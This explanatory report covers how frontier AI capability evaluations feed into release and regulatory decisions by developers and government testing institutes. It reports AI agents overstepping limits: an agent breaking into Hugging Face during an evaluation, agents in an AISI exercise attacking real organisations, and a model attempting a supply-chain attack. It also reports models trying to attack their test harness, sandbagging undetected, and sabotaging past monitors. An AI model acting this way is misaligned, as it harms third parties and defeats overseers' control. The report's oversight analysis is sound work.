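# How capability evaluations inform decisions about AI by developers, regulators and policymakers

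## What is a capability evaluation, and which decisions rest on it?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. The tests that matter most to public policy check for abilities that could help somebody cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. Companies run these tests before they release a model, governments run their own, and both use the results to decide who may use the model and on what terms. Most of the effort goes into testing frontier models, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the best available.

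The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, defines an evaluation as a structured test of a model's capabilities in a given domain (*Frontier Capability Assessments*, 2025). It uses "assessment" for the broader process of running several such tests and analysing what the results mean.

The practice took its present shape in 2023. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that test results should inform decisions about training, release and security, and that worrying results should delay or pause a training run. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed the same kind of test as a safety standard for regulators to adopt. The evaluation group ARC Evals, which later became METR, turned the idea into a template for companies, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under this template, a developer states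 in advance what level of ability it can handle with its present protections, and stops building stronger models if tests show that its models have passed that level. Anthropic (2023) published the first company policy of this type on 19 September, a week before the template appeared, and credited ARC Evals with the approach. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. Such documents are now called frontier safety frameworks, and the levels of ability they set are called capability thresholds. Between Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications, the UK hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and the main AI companies agreed there that frontier models should be tested for harmful capabilities both before and after deployment, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of the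 testing.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

A model's ability to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is separate from its tendency to write one unasked. Shevlane and colleagues called tests of ability "dangerous capability evaluations" and tests of a model's propensity to apply its abilities harmfully "alignment evaluations". Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that the model itself misbehaves. Under this rule, ability alone is reason for caution, and a developer needs both good evidence about the model's tendencies and strong controls against misuse before relaxing that caution. *PropensityBench* (2025), for example, tests tendencies and groups the behaviour it looks for by domain. For self-proliferation, meaning a model's spread beyond its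 developer's control, it lists seven capabilities based on the survival strategies of living things, from self-understanding to preserving a legacy.

Safeguard tests check whether the measures that limit misuse still work when somebody tries to get past them. These measures include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limiting who gets access. A prompt that defeats them is called a jailbreak. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues counted resistance to malicious users among the alignment evaluations. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British institute now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), treats safeguards as a separate area.

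The separation matters in practice because a refusal and an inability can produce the same low score. A model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero on a biology test, even if it could answer all of them correctly. Evaluators who want to measure ability therefore try to bypass the safeguards or test a version without them. In 2023, OpenAI planned to run the same tests on each model before and after adding safeguards, and to include copies given extra training in the misuse under study. A low score on the safeguarded version alone would not show whether the model lacks the ability or only refuses to use it, and users may be able to get past a refusal with a jailbreak.

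### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of capability evaluation. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among those in common use, tests knowledge of biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that might interest a malicious actor. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark by machine. AISI also sets open-ended questions, has another language model grade the replies against a rubric from domain experts, and calibrates that grader against human marks. Models do well at such tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which they surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. One drawback of question sets is saturation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that once many models score near the top, a benchmark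 hardly distinguishes between them.

In an agent task, the model has to do the work instead of describing it. Evaluators connect the model to software, called scaffolding, that lets it run commands, use tools and recover from errors. AISI uses many capture-the-flag challenges, which are computer security exercises in which the player must break into a target machine and find a hidden string of text, the flag. Scoring is automatic and depends only on whether the model produces the string.

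In expert red-teaming, a specialist tests the model in an open-ended session. AISI's experts sometimes take a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, and probe how much the model helps with each step. At other times they start from a broad goal (AISI's example is "make a lot of money") and see how far the model gets. Red-teaming examines a model in more depth than an automated test does, but less broadly, and experts usually run each scenario only once.

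An uplift study measures how much a model helps people perform a task. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, novices carry out a harmless simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the researchers compare success rates. The comparison group matters because people without the model still have search engines.

Evaluators mostly use the quicker methods first. AISI describes a tiered system that starts with automated tests lasting a few days, moves to one to two weeks of manual work if the first results look concerning, and then to several weeks of full red-teaming and possibly an uplift study. AISI also warns that if a quick test wrongly finds nothing concerning, evaluators never run the slower ones. It regards how far the quick tests can stand in for the slow ones as an open question.

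### From a score to a choice

People go from a test to a decision in four steps. They score the model, infer from the score what it can do, infer from that ability what risk it poses, and choose how to act. Each step needs an assumption that the previous one did not.

A developer gives its new model 50 capture-the-flag hacking tasks, and the model finds the flag in 35 of them, a score of 70%. This score measures hacking ability only if the model found the flags by hacking. For some tasks, it might instead have recalled a solution that was on the web when the developer collected its training data, or read a copy of the flag that an engineer left in the wrong folder.

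The claim about ability might be that the model can break into a small company's network without human help. The results support this claim only if the 50 tasks resemble such a network in the respects that matter. A real network may have staff who notice an intruder, while a practice target may allow unlimited mistakes. AISI has found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the others. The claim also assumes good elicitation, meaning a serious effort to draw out the model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. This matters most when the model fails, because a missed flag may only mean that the testers gave up early. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. A model's ability can also change after release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues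 (2026), in *Position*, point out that outsiders keep building better scaffolding and using more computing power on each task, and that a developer cannot predict all of this.

A developer would need less evidence for a more modest claim, such as that its new model is no better at hacking than last year's, which it judged safe to release. The test would then only have to rank the two models correctly, and rankings seem to carry over to new conditions better than absolute scores do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a famous test of image recognition, with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse but their order stayed the same. That result is for image classifiers and may not hold for hacking agents. Comparison with a safe predecessor also helps only if the new model is weaker or about level. If the new model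 is more capable than any before it, somebody has to make the absolute claim.

The claim about risk might be that an open release would lead to more successful attacks on small companies. That claim depends mostly on assumptions about people: who would use the model for crime, how much it would add to what they can already do with other tools and models (its marginal risk), whether a shortage of hacking skill was what held them back, and whether defenders would gain as much from the model as attackers. Evaluators cannot test these assumptions by counting the flags a model captures. AISI calls the missing work risk modelling, the mapping of specific pathways from an ability to a harm, and holds that evaluation results cannot become risk assessments without it. Judgements of this sort can end up inside a threshold, where few people notice them. When OpenAI defined its lowest level of cyber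 risk in 2023, it left out the discovery of software flaws, reasoning that the harm at that stage came from turning a flaw into a working attack and using it.

The developer must then choose what to do. Suppose it gives the model to selected security firms two months before anyone else. A critic could accept every claim so far and still object that two months is too long to make honest users wait, or too short to repair much. The choice therefore rests on a further assumption, which is a value judgement. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no single level of accuracy makes evidence good enough, and that the assessor must justify the standard of evidence by how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the alternatives are. By that reasoning, the same 70% could justify a restricted release but not an unrestricted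 one.

Capability evaluation can be confused with "risk evaluation". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows risk-management standards that use "risk evaluation" for the stage where an organisation compares a risk with its criteria for what is acceptable. A capability evaluation supplies evidence to the earlier stage, risk analysis.

Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general pattern as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the set of added assumptions, and I is the inference to be drawn. Inferences further from what was tested need more assumptions. The last inference is to a decision, and for this they ask that the decision rule reflect the real costs and benefits, treat subgroups fairly and not damage the wider system.

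Even with good evidence for every step, an argument may not support its conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, writes this as Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁), meaning that warrant for each of two inferences does not imply warrant for chaining them. In the invented case, the developer might support its claim about risk with a careful uplift study of students who used last year's model through a chat window. The 35 flags came from this year's model working alone. Both studies can be sound, but they concern different systems, users and conditions, and having "cyber" in both titles is not enough to connect their results. Reynolds gives a real example of an inference that went beyond its evidence. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination because of how they were built, and a later study measured hallucinations on more than 17% of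 queries.

### Who decides, and what they can undo

Developers train the models, run tests with deeper access than outsiders usually get, and make most of the decisions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with companies including xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. AISI does similar work for the British government. It does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science too young. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. California and New York have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test a model or review the developer's tests. One of them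 is METR, an independent nonprofit since December 2023. Outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Decision | Who takes it | How far they can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training | Developer | Easily: it can pause and resume, at a cost in time and computing power |
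| Use the model inside the company | Developer | It can withdraw access, but not what the model has already done or what a thief has taken |
| Release it to some users or to all | Developer, sometimes after government testing | It can narrow or end access; harm already done remains |
| Publish the weights | Developer | Not at all, once others hold copies |
| Designate it under a law | In the US, the director of the National Security Agency; in the EU, the European Commission | The authority can revoke it in principle |
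| Restrict it | Developer, or a government with the legal power | They can lift the restriction; users bear the cost meanwhile |
| Write new rules | Legislatures and agencies | Slowly, by amendment or repeal |

The people who assess the evidence inside a company are not always the ones who decide. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a process in which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides. Internal use is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. METR covered it from the start, saying that a developer that could not stop users from getting help with biological weapons would also have to keep the model from its own staff.

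Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, differs from the other decisions because it cannot be reversed. Shevlane and colleagues pictured release as gradual, with the developer widening access as evidence of safety builds up. A company that serves a model from its own computers can work that way, and it can tighten the safeguards or cut off access if someone's new scaffolding reveals an ability that the tests missed. Once the weights are public, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot cut off access. So the decision to publish depends most on evidence that an ability is absent, which tests are worst at providing.

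Designation is a newer decision that rests on evaluations. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs US agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, which are organisations selected for early access. The order states that this is not mandatory licensing, and it sets out no procedure for removing a designation. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not release it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions*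 (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that in October it was still unclear which models it covers. Because neither the benchmarks nor the framework is public, outsiders cannot check how scores lead to designations.

Legislators rely less directly on any single test. A statute based on this year's scores will apply to models that nobody has built yet, and if the scores turn out to be misleading, legislators have to pass another law to change it.

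## How does a developer turn test results into a release decision?

A developer has to act on a finished model's test results within weeks, and most of the leading companies have published the procedure they intend to follow. Twelve had published one by the time METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* came out. The most detailed are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI applied the second version of its framework to its model Astra in September 2026. Anthropic's policy is now at version 3.4, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1. In each case, the company identifies a harm, sets a level of ability that would make the harm more likely, tests whether the model has reached that level, and bases its safeguards on the result.

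### From a harm to a threshold

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it can describe a causal path from the ability to such a harm and build tests that reliably reflect the danger. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

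Requiring a test for each danger affects which dangers a developer tracks. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear weapons under its framework, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. A danger that is hard to measure may still be large. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, but it did so because it judged the harm too small to meet its definition of severe.

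Each tracked area has two thresholds, High and Critical.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole making of a threat without people |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
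| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI rates a model High if it makes existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI must put safeguards on a High model before releasing it and protect the model from theft during development. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and its guidance is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

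A model this capable can do harm before it is released. A thief could copy the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could attack other systems during training. In July 2026, agents working on one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations, ExploitGym, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A low estimate of a model's ability can therefore lead to weaker controls while testers are still checking whether the estimate is right.

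Anthropic sets four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of AI research. The definition for AI research is unusually exact. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Because progress compounds, Anthropic treats doubling the speed as squaring the yearly gain. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a year at double speed would bring 9² = 81. Somebody would still have to judge how much of a speed-up came from automation and how much from new staff or more chips.

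Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

### Testing early and late

OpenAI tests every planned release that could plausibly reach a threshold not covered by its existing safeguards. If its forecasts suggest that an unfinished model could already be dangerous, it also tests a version from the middle of development. It retests an existing model when it significantly changes the terms of use, for instance by letting customers train the model further. The testers use the highest settings, the best scaffolding they have and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats even the results of these tests as a lower bound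 on what the model can do.

OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the High or Critical capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model is above or below the capability threshold, or ask for slower work such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. It also considers how good the tests were, so a score alone does not settle the question.

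Anthropic used to run its tests on a fixed schedule. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). Under the present policy, it publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed. For a model that only its staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, so staff may use such a model for weeks before the public learns of those risks.

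### Showing that a threshold is crossed, and ruling it out

One success can show that a model has an ability, such as breaking out of a secure browser. To rule the ability out, testers have to show that no attacker with realistic skill, time and money could get the model to do it, and a hundred failed attempts cannot quite show that. Many models do well enough to worry the testers, but not well enough to prove that they have the ability, so the developer needs a rule for what to do when results are inconclusive.

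Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon and graders scored the plans. According to the model's system card, people with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. The margins of error were wide, and someone with a good written plan would still be far from having a working weapon. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models crossed its threshold for helping people with basic training make such weapons, but it concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4. It therefore released the model with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. These protections included classifiers to block dangerous biological exchanges and tighter security for the model's weights.

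This rule is cautious, but if developers can never rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold no longer helps them distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. By February 2026, Anthropic was close to that point with its threshold for automated AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that this was becoming harder to establish and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. In cybersecurity, OpenAI began to plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High. Once a company assumes that a model is dangerous, its release decision depends mostly on whether the safeguards are good enough.

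### Choosing safeguards, deciding and publishing

By 2025 OpenAI had dropped its plan to judge safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, calling the approach flawed. An attacker who meets a refusal can reword the request. OpenAI's staff now list the ways a harm could occur, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure whether a safeguard works and how well it must work. To show that malicious users will not cause the harm, OpenAI can argue that they cannot get the necessary help from the model, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The staff put these arguments into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk.

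The Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation on both reports, and the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for a year at a time and can act without them, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which supported this process by assessing catastrophic risks, and had divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

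At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide about deployment. They normally make the decision first and then promptly share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. But Anthropic needs explicit approval from the board and the trust when it relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument, which holds that its models are acceptable partly because competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

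Google DeepMind has disclosed less. It named three internal councils in version 2.0 of its framework, but in version 3.0 (September 2025) it replaced them with an unnamed "appropriate governance function" (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

The last step is to publish an account of the decision. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results and its reasons for going ahead, and to describe the safeguards for models above High. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. Both companies can leave out sensitive details, but Anthropic promises to say wherever it has done so.

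### Mythos Preview and Astra

A company can also restrict a model when no threshold requires it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, instead of offering it to the public, gave it to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and some 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The main concern was the model's skill at turning software flaws into attacks. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published that month, Anthropic reported a test on flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

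None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks, so the policy did not require the company to hold back Mythos Preview. A developer can restrict a model more than its written thresholds require, but it can also lift a voluntary restriction at any time, and outsiders would have no commitment to hold it to.

OpenAI's decision about Astra was closer to the written procedure. On 7 August 2026, based on tests from the previous few days and the views of experts, it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

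Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described how this was affecting development. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. When a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

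By 1 September OpenAI had resolved its doubts and designated Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with much less output. During this test it also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. Experts then tried it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary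 user's account full control.

These results leave little doubt that Astra has the ability in question, but they do not quite match the definition. A model is Critical if it can exploit flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described only a few targets, so the company had to generalise from them. That seems reasonable, since wrongly classifying Astra as Critical would have led only to some unnecessary protection.

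OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were sufficient, and a mistake there would do much more harm. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every jailbreak were an independent attempt with the same chance of success, an attacker would have a roughly even chance of getting through within eight tries, since 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.49. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why refusals alone would not be enough. OpenAI added classifiers, monitoring across conversations and stricter limits for accounts that looked risky. It first offered advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

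OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do unprompted. On the hardest ExploitGym tasks, it gave models the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. But the card says Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the internal monitors. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

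OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. In 2025 it had said it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision. The guidance to halt development had become a partial pause, with smaller-scale work continuing under stricter controls. OpenAI may well have been right that the new protections were enough, but it was judging its own model against requirements it had been writing during the preceding weeks.

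### Kimi K3.1 Pro and published weights

The Chinese developer Moonshot had fewer safeguards to choose from in October 2026, because it planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and could not control access after that. It had to build the protection into the model itself, so it removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

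On those figures, the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which may be why removing specialised material had such a modest effect. Outsiders can also train a published model further and may restore some of what the developer removed. OpenAI lists training-data filtering as a possible safeguard and advises testers to try further training on any model whose weights the company plans to release. Without such a test, the 81% applies only to the model as Moonshot released it, and attackers might get more out of it after further training.

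### Reviews before staff use

OpenAI now makes part of the decision earlier, when its own employees start to use a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved the monitoring. It went further with Astra, requiring a model to pass a set of alignment evaluations before staff could use it, and then restricting its use for a period before employees could use it widely as a coding agent.

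In November 2026 OpenAI made such checks a general requirement. *Managing frontier AI risk* described one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It also introduced safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI had again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

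Splitting the decision lets the company learn from one stage before it approves the next. Employees give a model longer and messier tasks than most tests do, so their experience can reveal problems that matter for release. But they use it inside the company's own systems, where a failure could do a lot of damage, and the first review has to take place before they have used it.

### Can a company rewrite its own thresholds?

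All these procedures depend on documents that the companies wrote themselves. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from across the twelve would have scored 54%, so unsolved science does not fully explain the low scores. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%, although other industries have long used boards, risk officers and auditors.

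Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead, but none reached 25% for defining how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies relied heavily on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". OpenAI's rule for release has the same weakness. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but states no limit, so nobody outside the company can tell what would be insufficient.

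The grades assess what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. The researchers mostly checked whether a commitment existed, which is easier than judging its quality, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's grade is based on its policy before a major rewrite in February 2026.

A more general objection to thresholds is that they cannot bind a company that is free to change them. The most important example is Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic now states that it cannot commit to following those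 recommendations on its own. Anthropic also made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its Level 3 security had to withstand. Other companies have made small changes too. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research by a speed-up, such as twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but in version 3.0 of its framework it referred only to "historical rates".

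Anthropic replies that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that nobody can yet specify in much detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. It has replaced the old commitment with new duties, including regular Risk Reports and public goals against which it grades itself. Later versions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic still says it may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The argument about competition is a serious reason for a weaker promise, but it does not show that the remaining promises will hold when competition gets worse.

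OpenAI has a narrower clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. This last condition gives less protection than it seems to, because if several companies each promised only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, all of them could lower their standards whenever that company did. Stelling and colleagues raise the same worry about developers that measure their risk against competitors.

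Some revisions tighten the rules or correct mistakes. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 raised the security standard for misuse risks and added protection against insiders. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0 to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Stelling and colleagues read the same definitions as less precise, and the removal of the number from the AI research definition supports their reading. They credit Anthropic for explaining its rewrite at length, because without reasons an outsider cannot easily tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens the rules. Anthropic's board approves each change after consulting the trust, and the company publishes what changed. Even so, Anthropic does not consider self-regulation the best arrangement and would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems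 are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

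## What do government testing institutes do with their findings?

A government institute can test a company's model before release, but the company still decides whether to release it. CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain do most of this testing. Both rely on developers for access and report their findings mainly to the developer and to other parts of government.

### Access by agreement

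CAISI started under President Biden as the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. It made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents about its work call it CAISI.

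On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST, which houses CAISI, the agreements let the government evaluate models before public release, test them again afterward, and carry out joint research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its work concerns national security and what NIST calls "the state of international AI competition".

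The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also works by agreement. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft on the same day CAISI did. AISI and CAISI have had an agreement since April 2024 to share research and access to models. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

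The American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. This small budget limits how many models the institute can examine closely and makes the British institute's results more useful to Washington.

### What they test, and for how long

AISI chooses to test models that seem likely to match or beat the best available. It judges this partly by the computing power used in training, which tends to predict ability, but it accepts that this method could miss a dangerous model. It tests for help with chemical and biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks, the ability to act for long periods without people, and effects on users, such as manipulation. It also tests the models' safeguards. CAISI focuses on abilities that matter to national security,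 and its agreements allow testing in classified settings.

To judge whether a model would help a particular kind of attacker, testers need to know what such attackers already have and where they get stuck. Government intelligence agencies may hold information about this that companies lack. The AI Security Institute gives this as a reason for state testing and notes that detailed work on paths to harm often needs highly sensitive information.

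Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. As in a company's own tests, this keeps evaluators from mistaking a refusal for an inability. It also prepares the government for cases where the safeguards no longer work, for example because someone has stolen the weights or found a reliable jailbreak.

Institutes often have little time for testing. Even AISI's quickest automated tests can take one to two weeks, including checking the results and writing them up. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements gives no minimum period. The 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 would be enough for the quicker tests but could run out before full red-teaming is finished.

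Removing safeguards also makes the tests more dangerous. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents in a cybersecurity exercise had open internet access and that some of their safety filters were off. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs (about 8%) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that other people rely on.

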